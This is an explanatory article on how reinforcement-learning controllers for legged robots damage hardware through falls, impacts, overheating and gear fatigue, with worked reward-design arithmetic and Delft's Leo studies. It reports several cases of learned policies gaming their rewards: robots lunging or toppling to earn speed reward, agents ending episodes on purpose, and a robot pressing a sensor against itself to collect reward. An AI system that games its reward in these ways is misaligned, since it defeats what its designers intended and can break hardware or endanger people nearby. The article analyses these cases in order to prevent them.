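# Hardware damage in trials of learned legged-robot locomotion

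## How a legged robot learns to walk and what breaks when it falls

Legged robots walk, run or climb on jointed limbs. Most current work uses quadrupeds or humanoids. Quadrupeds have four legs, usually with three motors in each. The dog-sized ANYmal weighs about 32 kg, and the Go2, made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, weighs about 15 kg, according to its product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*. Humanoids balance a heavy upper body on two feet, which makes them far easier to topple. Unitree lists its G1 humanoid at about 35 kg and 1.32 m tall, with 23 joints.

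Engineers used to write walking controllers for legged robots by hand, and could spend months tuning one for a single manoeuvre. Many now use reinforcement learning, which trains the controller by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The usual error is a fall. Falls crack housings, jam gears and can injure people nearby. A controller can also learn to use falling as a way to cover ground.

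### The training loop

Training produces a policy, the learned controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies for the robot ANYmal in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, using a set-up that is still a reasonable template.

At every control step, the policy receives an observation of the direction of gravity relative to the trunk, the trunk's height and velocity, the angle and speed of each joint now and a few hundredths of a second ago, the previous motor command, and the walking speed and turning rate that the operator wants. The policy then outputs an action, in this case twelve target angles, one per joint. A spring-like rule at each joint converts the gap between the target and actual angles into torque, the twisting force that turns the joint. On the physical robot, this loop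 ran 200 times a second.

After each action the training program computes a reward from the reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does during training. For walking, the score falls when the trunk's velocity strays from the commanded velocity, and it falls further for costs such as high torque. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

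where r with a subscript is the reward at that step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Hwangbo and colleagues set γ at 0.9988 for walking, which halves the weight of a reward about every 5.8 seconds. The weights inside the formula need care too. With low penalties on torque and joint speed the robot moved unnaturally, and with high ones it simply stood still, so the team started the penalties low and raised them as training went on.

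An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting pose to a stopping condition. In the ANYmal work, an episode lasted six seconds unless a termination rule ended it early because the trunk touched the ground or a joint passed its limits. The policy then received a fixed penalty, and the robot restarted from a new pose. Such a rule also determines which impacts count as failures. A trunk strike ends the episode, but a hard landing on the feet or knees does not, so only the reward function can discourage it.

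### Simulation and the physical machine

Most of this trial and error now takes place in a physics simulator, mainly because it is fast and a simulated fall breaks nothing. Hwangbo and colleagues simulated nine days of walking in four hours on a desktop computer. They also trained a recovery policy, a term for controllers that restore balance before a fall or, as in their case, stand the robot up after one. That training took 79 simulated days and eleven hours of computing.

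Running a simulator-trained policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and errors in the simulated physics can make the robot fall at this stage. When the same team trained policies with two simpler models of ANYmal's motors, neither policy could take a single step on the robot without falling, and the limbs shook violently. The version that worked used a small neural network that had learned the motors' behaviour from less than four minutes of recorded data. It also used domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can still work when the simulation is inaccurate. The team trained on thirty variants of the robot, with the mass of each body part changed by up to 15 per cent and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 cm.

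The alternative is to train on the robot itself, which removes the mismatch with the simulator but means that every early mistake happens on real hardware. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a report on work at Google, explains that legged robots are inherently unstable, so a robot that is still learning will probably fall and could be damaged. Learning also requires the robot to try states and actions that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Operators therefore keep an emergency stop within reach, a switch that immediately cuts power or triggers a safe mode. A common safe mode is damping mode, in which the motors resist movement without steering the joints to a target, so the robot sinks instead of collapsing but still hits the floor.

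### Inside a leg joint

The actuator that drives an electric leg joint has a motor, a gearbox and at least one sensor. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, turns fast but produces little torque, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. With a gear ratio of N to 1, the rotor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives roughly N times the motor's torque. An encoder measures the joint's angle. ANYmal's joints also have a spring after a high-ratio gearbox, and a second encoder measures how far the spring bends.

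Other robots leave out the spring and use a large motor with a low gear ratio, a design known as quasi-direct drive. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) gives 5:1 to 15:1 as the typical range. The MIT Cheetah, a running quadruped, uses 5.8:1, and the open-source quadruped in *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) uses 9:1.

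A low gear ratio helps the joint give way when the foot hits the ground and the ground pushes the leg upward. The joint can only turn if the rotor turns with it, and with a ratio of N:1 the rotor must accelerate N times as fast as the joint. If the rotor has inertia J (its resistance to being spun up) and the joint has acceleration α, the rotor needs a torque of J × N × α. The gearbox multiplies that torque by N again at the joint, which gives N² × J × α. The leg therefore behaves as if it carried a flywheel of inertia N²J, and the torque needed to spin it up passes through the gear teeth. Raising the ratio from 6:1 to 60:1 makes the same rotor a hundred times harder to turn from the joint.

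In *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, Wensing, Wang and colleagues estimate the peak landing force for a simplified leg. Their model connects a body mass to a light leg below it through a rotating actuator, and the leg lands on a stiff spring representing the footpad and floor. The peak force is close to v√(km), where v is the landing speed, k is the spring's stiffness and m is the effective mass that the ground has to stop. If the actuator had no inertia, m would be the mass of the leg alone. As the inertia increases, m approaches the combined mass of the leg and body, as if the joints were locked.

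Wensing and colleagues' approximate values for the Cheetah are a 32 kg body, a 3 kg leg and a footpad stiffness of a million newtons per metre. These give an effective mass of about 4 kg and a peak force of about 2 kN in a landing at 1 m/s. Tripling the gear ratio alone would raise these figures to about 10 kg and 3.2 kN, and multiplying it by ten would raise them to 27 kg and 5.2 kN. With the original gearing, the force spike lasts about 6 milliseconds, while a policy running at 200 steps a second issues a new command every 5 milliseconds, so software has almost no chance to soften an impact already under way. The researchers conclude that actuator inertia largely determines the highest loads in legs and gearboxes, and warn that too high a gear ratio can break a leg on contact.

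### What breaks

The most visible damage comes from shock to the structure and sensors. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a 42 kg humanoid fall without padding after slips, trips and power cuts. Within one to three falls it needed repairs for failures such as cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed or broken actuators. Wear patterns on scrapped humanoids matched the team's simulated falls, with most of the damage on the sides of the body and near protruding joints. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller biped at Disney Research took most damage at the head, followed by the shoulders and elbows. Body shape and the price of the parts probably both explain the difference. When Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored falls of the Unitree G1 in *SafeFall*, they weighted a blow to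 the head or hands two thousand times as heavily as one to the torso, because cameras, laser scanners and finger mechanisms are expensive and fragile.

Meng and colleagues distinguish three loads that people often lump together as "impact". Contact force acts between a part of the robot and whatever it hits, and cracks shells. Joint reaction force holds two neighbouring links together and strains bearings and mounts. Joint torque twists the actuator.

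Too much torque in a single impact can deform or break gear teeth. Meng and colleagues simulated falls of a G1 whose walking policy kept running through the impact, and peak torque on the worst-loaded joint averaged about 12 times what it was designed for. They estimate that actuators often survive brief peaks of three to five times their rating, so these falls went well beyond that range. In physical tests, Wang and colleagues dropped bare joint modules onto concrete from 1 m, and the modules consistently deformed or jammed after about twenty drops.

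Gears can also fail under repeated loads that are each too small to break a tooth. Each time the torque reverses, the teeth cross the backlash, the small gap between them, and strike each other on the opposite face. Thousands of these strikes can grow a crack from the root of a tooth, a process called fatigue. *MOBIUS* (2025), which describes a biped that also crawls, climbs and rolls, reports that the robot's spur gears are prone to fatigue under the repeated impacts of two-legged walking. Researchers measured gearbox fatigue in a small biped named Leo while it was learning.

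Motors can overheat without any impact. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so doubling a joint's torque quadruples the heat. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) walked a Go2 at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back under an ordinary learned policy. After 19 minutes, one motor reached the shutdown threshold of about 86 °C. A second policy, trained with a penalty on predicted heat, carried the same load for 174 minutes until the battery ran out, so the first walk had been limited by its gait rather than by the motors. A standard reward barely reflects the problem because motors take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts seconds. The automatic shutdown protects the motor from sustained overheating, which may damage hardware, according to *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and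 Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026). However, a shutdown in mid-stride removes the torque holding the robot up.

### The energy of a fall

A falling robot releases energy E = mgh, where m is its mass, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and h is the drop of its centre of mass. A 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.6 m, roughly from standing to lying, releases about 206 J. The average force needed to absorb this energy is E divided by the stopping distance.

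| Robot and drop | Energy | Average force, 1 cm stop | Average force, 5 cm stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg humanoid, 0.6 m | 206 J | 20.6 kN | 4.1 kN |
| 15 kg quadruped, 0.25 m | 37 J | 3.7 kN | 0.7 kN |

The humanoid weighs about 343 N. Stopping its fall over 1 cm loads it with sixty times its weight, compared with twelve times over 5 cm. Much of the work on padding and on fall-protection policies (controllers trained to make an unavoidable fall less damaging) aims to increase the stopping distance or to spread the force over sturdier parts.

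The calculation treats the robot as a single mass that falls freely from rest and loses all its energy in one impact. A real robot pivots as it topples, may land in stages on its knees, hands and trunk, and loses some energy in its joints on the way down, all of which can soften the main impact. Forward speed adds energy. The calculation also gives an average, and the peak is higher. If the contact behaves like a simple spring, the peak is twice the average.

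Measurements suggest that bare, rigid parts can stop in well under 1 cm. Wang and colleagues dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 m, an energy of only 49 J, and recorded a peak force of 86.8 kN on the unpadded surface, which corresponds to a stopping distance of around a millimetre. With a 12 mm pad of a material that stiffens on impact, the peak fell to 11.2 kN. The figures available for whole robots are less certain. Meng and colleagues obtained an average peak contact force of about 4 kN for unprotected G1 falls, close to the 5 cm case, but they did so in a simulator, and simulated contact forces are unreliable. Strauch and colleagues had to cap them at 10 kN in training because the physics engine sometimes produced absurdly large values.

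### Falling gaits, accidental falls and wear

In a falling gait, the robot moves forward by falling or lunging and hitting the ground hard. The impacts recur because they are part of the movement the policy learned, typically under a reward function that did not account for them.

A robot that falls by accident, because it slips or meets a push it cannot absorb, loses the reward it was earning by staying up, so further training should make such falls rarer. In a falling gait, the lunge itself earns reward, so further training under the same reward makes it more dependable. A falling gait also makes impacts much more frequent. A 15 kg quadruped that drops its trunk 0.25 m once a second lands sixty times a minute at up to 37 J each time, whereas the bare joints in the tests by Wang and colleagues lasted about twenty drops, though from a greater height.

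A robot can also overheat its motors or fatigue its gears without falling, even while it walks upright and tracks its commands perfectly. A report that gives only the number of falls leaves out this wear. It can also leave out a falling gait if the termination rule doesn't class the landing as a fall.

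## How a reward can teach a robot to move by falling

A robot can learn to move by falling if falling earns more reward than walking, even when the learning algorithm has no bugs. Most of the evidence comes from simulated bodies.

### Simulated precedents

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design virtual creatures out of jointed blocks. Such an algorithm scores a population of designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims had hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to move further.

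A rigid tower of height H metres that topples about its base moves its centre of mass sideways by about H/2, which averages H/20 metres per second over ten seconds. A 10 m tower therefore scores 0.5 m/s without any control, and a taller one scores more. Sims prevented this by letting each creature collapse in a simulation without friction or joint forces until its centre of mass had settled, and only then starting to score it.

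Closing one loophole can open another. Lehman and colleagues describe a later project in which Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored nearly ten times better without jumping. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

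Reinforcement learning can also teach a body of fixed shape to move by falling. Irpan (2018), in an essay on the difficulties of the method, describes a failed training run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that ended with the robot moving along on its back. Irpan guesses that the policy first fell forward through random movement, and learned to do so consistently because falling earned more reward than standing still. In this account, it then learned that one hard push produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. From there, sliding along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running.

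Irpan separates this from reward hacking, in which an unintended behaviour earns more than the intended one. HalfCheetah would have earned more by running, but the policy had settled into a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves. Irpan considers local optima much more common. Better exploration may be enough to escape one, whereas fixing a reward hack requires a different reward.

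Researchers usually end a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops below a set height. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case in which Batra and colleagues removed that rule. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Batra's team was searching for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. The result therefore shows that the humanoid could move this way once the rule was removed, but it doesn't show that a reward for speed alone would have selected this gait.

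In most of these cases the body falls once and then slides, rolls or stops. A physical robot cannot grow taller, so to keep moving by falling, it must repeatedly lift its body with its motors and drop it.

There are few documented cases on physical robots. The closest evidence comes from teams that took precautions against damage. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) gave a physical hopping leg no reward for landing on its ankle, because such landings could damage it. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) did not run one simulator-trained policy on their ANYmal because its aggressive motions might have broken the robot. Such precautions probably explain part of the shortage of cases. Publishing habits may also contribute, since Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to treat these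 results as nuisances to fix and share them by word of mouth.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has to cross a line 3 m away. It earns 10 points for crossing, and loses 1 point for each second and w points for every 100 J of impact, where w is a weight the designer chooses. Ordinary footsteps count as zero impact.

Suppose a reward gives a robot 10 points for covering 3 m, minus 1 point per second and w points per 100 J of impact. A robot that walks at 0.5 m/s takes 6 seconds and scores 10 − 6 = 4. A robot with a falling gait averages 1 m/s, including the time it needs to get back up, so it takes 3 seconds. It falls three times at 200 J each, roughly what a 35 kg humanoid releases when it drops from standing to lying, and scores 10 − 3 − 6w = 7 − 6w. The falling gait therefore scores higher whenever w is below 0.5. If the designer leaves impact out of the reward, w is zero and the falling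 gait scores 7, compared with 4 for walking.

The designer might respond with a termination rule that ends the episode at the first fall. The falling gait then stops after about a second, well short of the line, and scores −1 − 2w. But if falling across the line still counts as a crossing, the robot can walk 2.4 m in 4.8 seconds and then dive the last 0.6 m in 0.4 seconds. This scores 10 − 5.2 − 2w, or 4.8 − 2w, which is higher than the score for walking the whole way when w is below 0.4. In that case, the rule reduces the number of falls from three to one but doesn't eliminate them.

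Now suppose the robot earns the 10 points only if it stays upright for a second after crossing the line. The extra second lowers the walking score to 3. If the termination rule also applies, a dive ends the episode before the robot can earn anything and scores −5.2 − 2w, so walking scores higher than diving at any w, including zero.

The standing requirement is not enough on its own. If falls do not end the episode, a robot with a falling gait can get up after its third fall, stand for a second and score 6 − 6w. This is still more than it would score by walking if w is below 0.5.

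| Rules | Walking | Falling gait | Final dive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing counts, falls allowed | 4 | 7 − 6w | 4.8 − 2w | Falling gait if w < 0.5 |
| First fall ends the episode, crossing still counts | 4 | −1 − 2w | 4.8 − 2w | Dive if w < 0.4 |
| Must stand for 1 s after the line, falls allowed | 3 | 6 − 6w | At most 3.8 − 2w | Falling gait if w < 0.5 |
| Must stand for 1 s, and first fall ends the episode | 3 | −1 − 2w | −5.2 − 2w | Walking at any w |

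The critical weight also depends on the robot. A 15 kg quadruped that drops its trunk 0.25 m releases only about 37 J, so three drops incur a penalty of about 1.1w. At the same speeds and under the first set of rules, its falling gait would earn the higher reward until w reached about 2.7. A designer who copied a safe weight from the humanoid could therefore get a quadruped that lunges. The arithmetic is the same when a language model writes the reward instead of an engineer, as in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026).

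### Before the robot can reach the goal

The table compares finished behaviours, but a policy can't perform any of them at the start of training. Heim and colleagues point out that if a robot earns a reward only for reaching a target, a policy that falls over immediately and one that hops in place both score zero. Hopping in place arguably solves part of the problem, but the equal scores don't lead the learning algorithm to favour it.

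A common response is to reward progress along the way, which can also reward falling. Suppose the robot in the worked example earns its 10 points at a rate of 3.3 per metre. A single forward fall of 0.6 m now earns 2 points, while hopping in place still earns nothing. An untrained robot also falls forward readily, so this may be the first behaviour that training reinforces. This matches Irpan's account of HalfCheetah.

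Heim and colleagues used a physical leg to measure how much of the reward landscape was flat. The leg weighed 600 g with its payload, hung from a boom, and had one motor at the hip and a springy, unpowered ankle. The reward was average forward speed, except that a potentially damaging landing earned zero. Because the policy had only two adjustable numbers, the centre and size of a regular hip swing, the team could test the whole range and map the reward for each combination.

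Only 20 per cent of the range of settings earned any reward. Learning runs that started elsewhere searched at random because small changes in the settings did not affect the reward. The reward also dropped abruptly near its peak, where a slightly different swing took the leg from its best speeds to zero. Beyond this drop, large swings tended to make the leg crash violently and damage the hardware. The team chose a swing frequency of 9 Hz as a compromise, since higher frequencies gave faster hopping but more violent failures.

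Giving no reward for a dangerous landing keeps the policy from gaining by it, but a violent crash then scores the same as a harmless failure. To address this, the team first made the task easier by removing payload. At 69 per cent of full weight, 46 per cent of the range of settings earned a reward. The researchers then restored the weight in two steps, because the best settings for the light leg were barely inside the rewarding region for the heavy one. A typical learning session took about ten minutes, and the most successful reached 0.35 m/s.

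A simulated robot can learn from falls that would be expensive on hardware. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) trained a simulated hopper partly from starting positions from which it could not avoid falling. From one poor initial policy, nine of ten training runs succeeded, compared with three of ten when every start was recoverable. The unrecoverable starts helped because the policy sometimes completed one more hop before falling, which gave the algorithm something to improve.

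### Charging for impact

The most direct remedy is to raise w, but a simulator has to compute the impact and the designer has to decide which impacts matter. Rudin and colleagues penalised the squared acceleration of the feet, since a foot that stops abruptly hits hard. They wanted to reduce impacts that made loud noises and could damage the motors and structure. They also penalised the number of collisions. A count gives a light scrape of the knee the same penalty as a hard blow, so it can discourage useful contact while penalising a slam too little. Some current simulation set-ups vary the penalty by body part instead. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) uses a penalty of 8 for the head or trunk and 0.2 for the calf.

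Hwangbo and colleagues' robot stood still when its penalties were too high, and the worked example helps explain why. A half-trained robot that stumbles three times and fails to reach the line in ten seconds scores −10 − 6w, while one that stands still for ten seconds scores −10. Walking to the line would earn 4, but until the policy can do that, any positive w makes standing still score higher than trying to walk. Standing still is then a local optimum, and a higher w makes it harder for training to move away from it.

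*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same problem and also phases the penalties in, multiplying them by a factor k that rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training.

This remedy has its own risk. While k is small, the reward barely penalizes falling, and the effective impact weight may be too low to stop lunging from earning the most reward. If the policy learns to lunge during that period, the later penalties must undo an established behavior. On a physical robot, these lightly penalized falls would still break parts.

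### Ending the episode at a fall

A termination rule cuts off future reward, so its effect depends on how much reward the robot would have received by staying up. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, a character that falls receives no reward for the rest of the episode. The rule also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

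Ending an episode when the robot falls can encourage falling if the robot loses points while it stays up. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), on balance control for a walking exoskeleton, warns that termination makes a policy cautious when rewards are always positive, but that otherwise the policy tends to end the episode on purpose. Irpan relays a colleague's example of an agent learning to navigate a room. The goal was too hard to reach and the agent kept losing points, so it learned to leave the permitted area and end the episode quickly.

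The worked example has this flaw because the robot loses a point every second. A robot that cannot yet reach the line scores −10 by standing for ten seconds. If it drops to the ground after half a second, it scores −0.5 − 2w, which is higher than −10 whenever w is below 4.75. That threshold is more than nine times the weight needed to make walking score higher than the falling gait.

A fixed penalty for ending the episode early removes the incentive to fall. In *Quadruped Locomotion on Non-Rigid Terrain using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the robot loses 10 points if its trunk drops below 20 cm or pitches more than 15 degrees, or if any part except a foot touches the ground. The same penalty in the worked example would lower the reward for the early fall to −10.5 − 2w, slightly worse than standing, and the reward for the final dive to −5.2 − 2w.

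The drawback is that the robot may avoid anything risky. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy trained with an ordinary speed-tracking reward stopped in front of obstacles and never crossed them. The team added a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the commanded speed. This bonus rewards progress again, so it has to be weighed against the incentive to lunge.

A strict fall rule can also miss damage to a robot that stays upright. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated 1.91 m humanoid to walk on rough ground with no reward term for its waist joint. The waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. This policy earned a higher reward than a corrected version and fell less often, in 2.8 per cent of cases compared with 5.3 per cent. On a physical robot, it would have pressed the joint against its stop throughout the walk.

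### Deadlines and standing still

Falling scores well in the worked example because the reward favors speed, so another option is to stop rewarding speed. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the line within eight seconds and loses none for the time it takes. Walking then scores 10, the falling gait scores 10 − 6w and the dive scores 10 − 2w. Walking scores highest at any w above zero, so the designer no longer has to balance speed against impact.

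Rudin and colleagues built their reward on this principle. If a robot earns points continuously for being close to a target, they argue, its best strategy is to get there as fast as possible, which produces needlessly aggressive and dangerous motion. Their version paid the robot only during the last second of a six-second episode. The payment rate was

1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. A robot on the target earned the full rate of 1, and a robot 1 m away earned half. It was free to choose its route and gait, and could slow down to reduce its penalties for torque and impact without losing any of the main reward.

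If the window for earning the reward is too short, the researchers warn, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In the simulator the episode then ends and the robot resets, but a physical robot would crash. A window long enough to force a stable stop serves the same purpose as the standing requirement in the worked example.

For comparison, the team trained an aggressive policy that earned the distance reward throughout the episode, and they kept it off the real ANYmal. In simulation, the two policies needed similar squared torque per metre travelled, and at higher speeds the aggressive one needed slightly less, so an energy measurement would not have revealed the danger.

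The gentler reward also let the robot cross wider gaps in simulation. The policy with the deadline crossed gaps of up to 1.2 m at a 95 per cent success rate, compared with 0.65 m for the continuously rewarded policy and 0.15 m for one trained to hold a commanded speed. The physical robot made a 0.6 m jump and climbed onto a 0.55 m box.

This reward caused problems in training. Discounting gave later penalties less weight, so the policy learned to put off walking until the last moment and then run at the target. This brought back some of the haste the deadline was meant to remove, and the team had to add a penalty for standing almost still more than half a metre from the target. Training also became less stable, and a change of random seed could make a whole run fail.

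A reward for standing still also has to be defined carefully. Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the speed error and σ was 0.5 m/s. This curve is flat near zero, so a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still collected 85 per cent of the maximum. If creeping made balancing even a little easier, it earned more reward overall than standing still. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which does not flatten near zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

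### Reference motions

Designers can reward a robot for resembling a reference motion they already consider acceptable, instead of listing everything it should avoid. For two-legged walking, *Learning Spring Mass Locomotion* (2020) explains that this discourages strange, exploitative gaits because a lunge looks nothing like the reference. A reference can also include the recovery. In *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reference switches to a normal standing pose after each save, so the robot is rewarded for regaining its footing after it leaps for the ball.

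Penalizing a robot for departing from motions it has already learned narrows the range of solutions it can find. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) compares six quadruped policies trained with different penalties for departing from motions learned on flat ground. All six did well on nearly flat terrain. The policies with the strictest penalties struggled on high steps and steep slopes, where the robot needed to move differently. With very weak penalties, the robot succeeded often, but its gait no longer followed the motions meant to keep it well behaved.

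A reference motion can also be impossible to follow. Bora designed one in which the humanoid stood on one leg with every joint angle within its limits. But the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that copied the pose would topple. Under a large penalty for falling, the policy kept both feet on the ground. Neither a rule against falls nor the average tracking error could detect this failure. The average error stayed below 0.07 radians, while the lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian.

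Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, and none produced a real one-legged stance. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the foot. The simulated robot could then keep its other foot off the ground for the whole motion by playing back the corrected joint angles, before any further learning.

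## The Leo robot: first measurements of damage during learning, 2012 to 2017

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used a small biped called Leo to study how trial-and-error learning wears out a physical robot. They built Leo to learn to walk on its own hardware, but learning broke its gearboxes within minutes.

### Eight hours of walking, five minutes of learning

Schuitema (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*, describes Leo as about 50 cm tall and 1.7 kg, with seven off-the-shelf servo motors. A boom stops it from tipping sideways and makes it walk in circles. Foam pads cushion its falls, and an arm lets it stand up again.

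Under a hand-written controller, Leo took more than 43,000 steps in about eight hours, including 2.3 hours of rest to cool the motors. A software bug ended the test, and an inspection then found severe damage in the hip gearboxes. An early version of the robot lasted about five minutes when learning to walk. Schuitema regularly found gears with broken teeth, although all the gears were metal. Elastic couplings between the motors and the limbs raised the average time between hip failures to about 30 minutes.

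That was still far too short for learning from scratch. In simulation, Leo needed three to six hours and at least 5,000 falls to learn to walk, and Schuitema judged that the real robot would not survive so many. So in the one long learning run on the physical robot, the hand-written controller controlled Leo for the first few minutes while the learning algorithm observed. The run lasted 4.5 hours, and by the end Leo walked about as well as it had under the hand-written controller. Leo broke roughly every 30 minutes, usually at a hip gearbox. Schuitema did not repeat the experiment because parts and repairs cost too much.

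The robot that lasted 30 minutes had both the hand-written controller and the elastic couplings, so the difference between five minutes and 30 doesn't show the effect of the controller alone.

The reward also had to keep Leo from lunging. The robot earned 300 points for each metre its swinging foot moved forward, so it could collect points by stretching out the leg and then falling over. Schuitema set the penalty for a fall at 125 points, which cancels the reward for 42 cm of foot travel. When the penalty was too small to cancel the reward for a lunge, the robot typically spent a long time repeating the lunge and did not explore ordinary walking. Van Diepen (2011) had also named punishment as a likely remedy in a master's thesis on the damage from Leo's mistakes.

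Broken parts could also change what the robot learned. In a simpler task, Leo had to place one foot on a step, and it earned the reward when sensors in the toe and heel both registered contact. In one experiment, the toe sensor had failed and was always on. The policy learned to curl the leg backwards and press the heel sensor against the robot's lower torso.

### How a torque reversal strikes the gears

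At each torque reversal, Leo's gear teeth struck each other across a backlash of about 0.01 radians, or half a degree. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, estimated the peak torque on the last gear from the energy of this strike. A motor that pushes with torque T across a gap θ gains energy Tθ before the teeth meet. The elastic coupling, with stiffness k, must then absorb that energy while the motor keeps pushing. If the limb is much heavier to turn than the motor, the peak torque is

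T + √(T² + 2Tθk)

At full voltage, Leo's hip motors produced about 2.5 Nm. With a coupling stiffness of 106 Nm per radian, the torque on the gear would peak at 5.9 Nm, more than twice the motor's torque. In a reversal at a third of the voltage, it would peak at about 2.4 Nm.

The difference in wear is much larger. In Meijdam's model, which uses published fatigue data for an aluminium alloy, the damage from a strike grows with the peak torque to the power of about 3.8. The full-voltage reversal therefore does about thirty times as much damage as the weaker one. The model adds up the damage from all reversals:

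J = Σ 1/(45Nₖ)

Here Nₖ is the number of strikes of that strength that a tooth can survive, and 45 is the number of teeth. The model assumes that the teeth wear equally and predicts that the gear will fail when J reaches 1.

An untrained policy often reverses the torque. Leo's learning algorithm began with random, optimistic estimates of how much reward each action would bring. An action usually turned out worse than its estimate, so the policy tried a different one next time. The motor voltages could therefore jump thirty times a second.

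Meijdam tested the idea on real gearboxes by attaching a 500 g weight to a motor, which gave it roughly the inertia of Leo's leg. Three gearboxes broke after 3.1 to 3.7 hours when the motor received a new random voltage twenty times a second. When Meijdam limited each change to a third of the maximum voltage, two gearboxes ran for more than 17 hours each without failing.

These tests show that smoother commands make gears last longer, but they cast doubt on random motion as the main cause of the five-minute failures. The test motor had a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than Leo's, which should have broken the gears sooner, yet the gears lasted about forty times as long. Meijdam concluded that random motion contributed little to Leo's short lifetime. Falls and footsteps may have done more damage, although the test may have differed from real learning in other ways. The more accurate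 version of the fatigue model predicted that the gearboxes in the random test would fail after 298 seconds, but they lasted more than three hours.

### Rules for trying new actions

In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) still attributed the five-minute failures to large, rapidly changing motor torques. They compared ways of exploring (trying actions that do not currently look best) in simulation, because tests on the real robot would have kept damaging it.

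The simulated Leo learned with SARSA, an older algorithm that stores an estimate Q(x, u) of the future reward from taking action u in state x. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α[r + γQ(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)]

Here r is the reward, x′ and u′ are the next state and action, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Every 0.033 seconds, the policy chose one of seven evenly spaced voltages from −10.7 to 10.7 V for each of three motors.

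The table below gives the rules for choosing a voltage uₖ at step k. U is the set of all seven voltages, and N contains only the previous voltage and its two neighbours, uₖ₋₁ − Δ and uₖ₋₁ + Δ, where Δ is 3.57 V. N₂ also includes the voltages 2Δ away. The expression best(U) means the voltage in U with the highest Q, and rand(U) a random choice from U. An exploring step has probability ε = 0.05.

| Rule | Ordinary step | Exploring step |
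|---|---|---|
| Greedy | best(U) | None |
| ε-greedy | best(U) | rand(U) |
| PADA | best(N) | rand(N) |
| PADA-2 | best(N₂) | rand(N₂) |
| OU | best(U) + Cnₖ | Every step |
| ε-PADA (new) | best(U) | rand(N) |
| ε-OU (new) | best(U) | best(U) + Cnₖ |
| OU-PADA (new) | best(N) + Cnₖ | Every step |
| AC-OU (new) | best(U) | uₖ₋₁ + θ(μ − uₖ₋₁) + σgₖ |

Meijdam devised the Previous Action-Dependent Action (PADA) rule. Under PADA, a motor needs six steps, or 0.2 seconds, to go from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other, whereas it can do so in one step under ε-greedy.

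OU stands for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a kind of random noise that drifts slowly:

nₖ = nₖ₋₁ + θ(μ − nₖ₋₁) + σgₖ

At each step, gₖ is a new random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ sets how quickly the noise returns to its mean μ. The researchers set μ to 0, θ to 0.001 and σ to 0.02, and multiplied the result by C = 10.7 V. The noise therefore changes by only about 0.2 V per step but takes about 33 seconds to fade, so it can push a motor in the same direction for many consecutive steps. AC-OU applies a similar formula directly to the previous voltage, with θ at 0.1 and σ at 2.

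### Fatigue against falls

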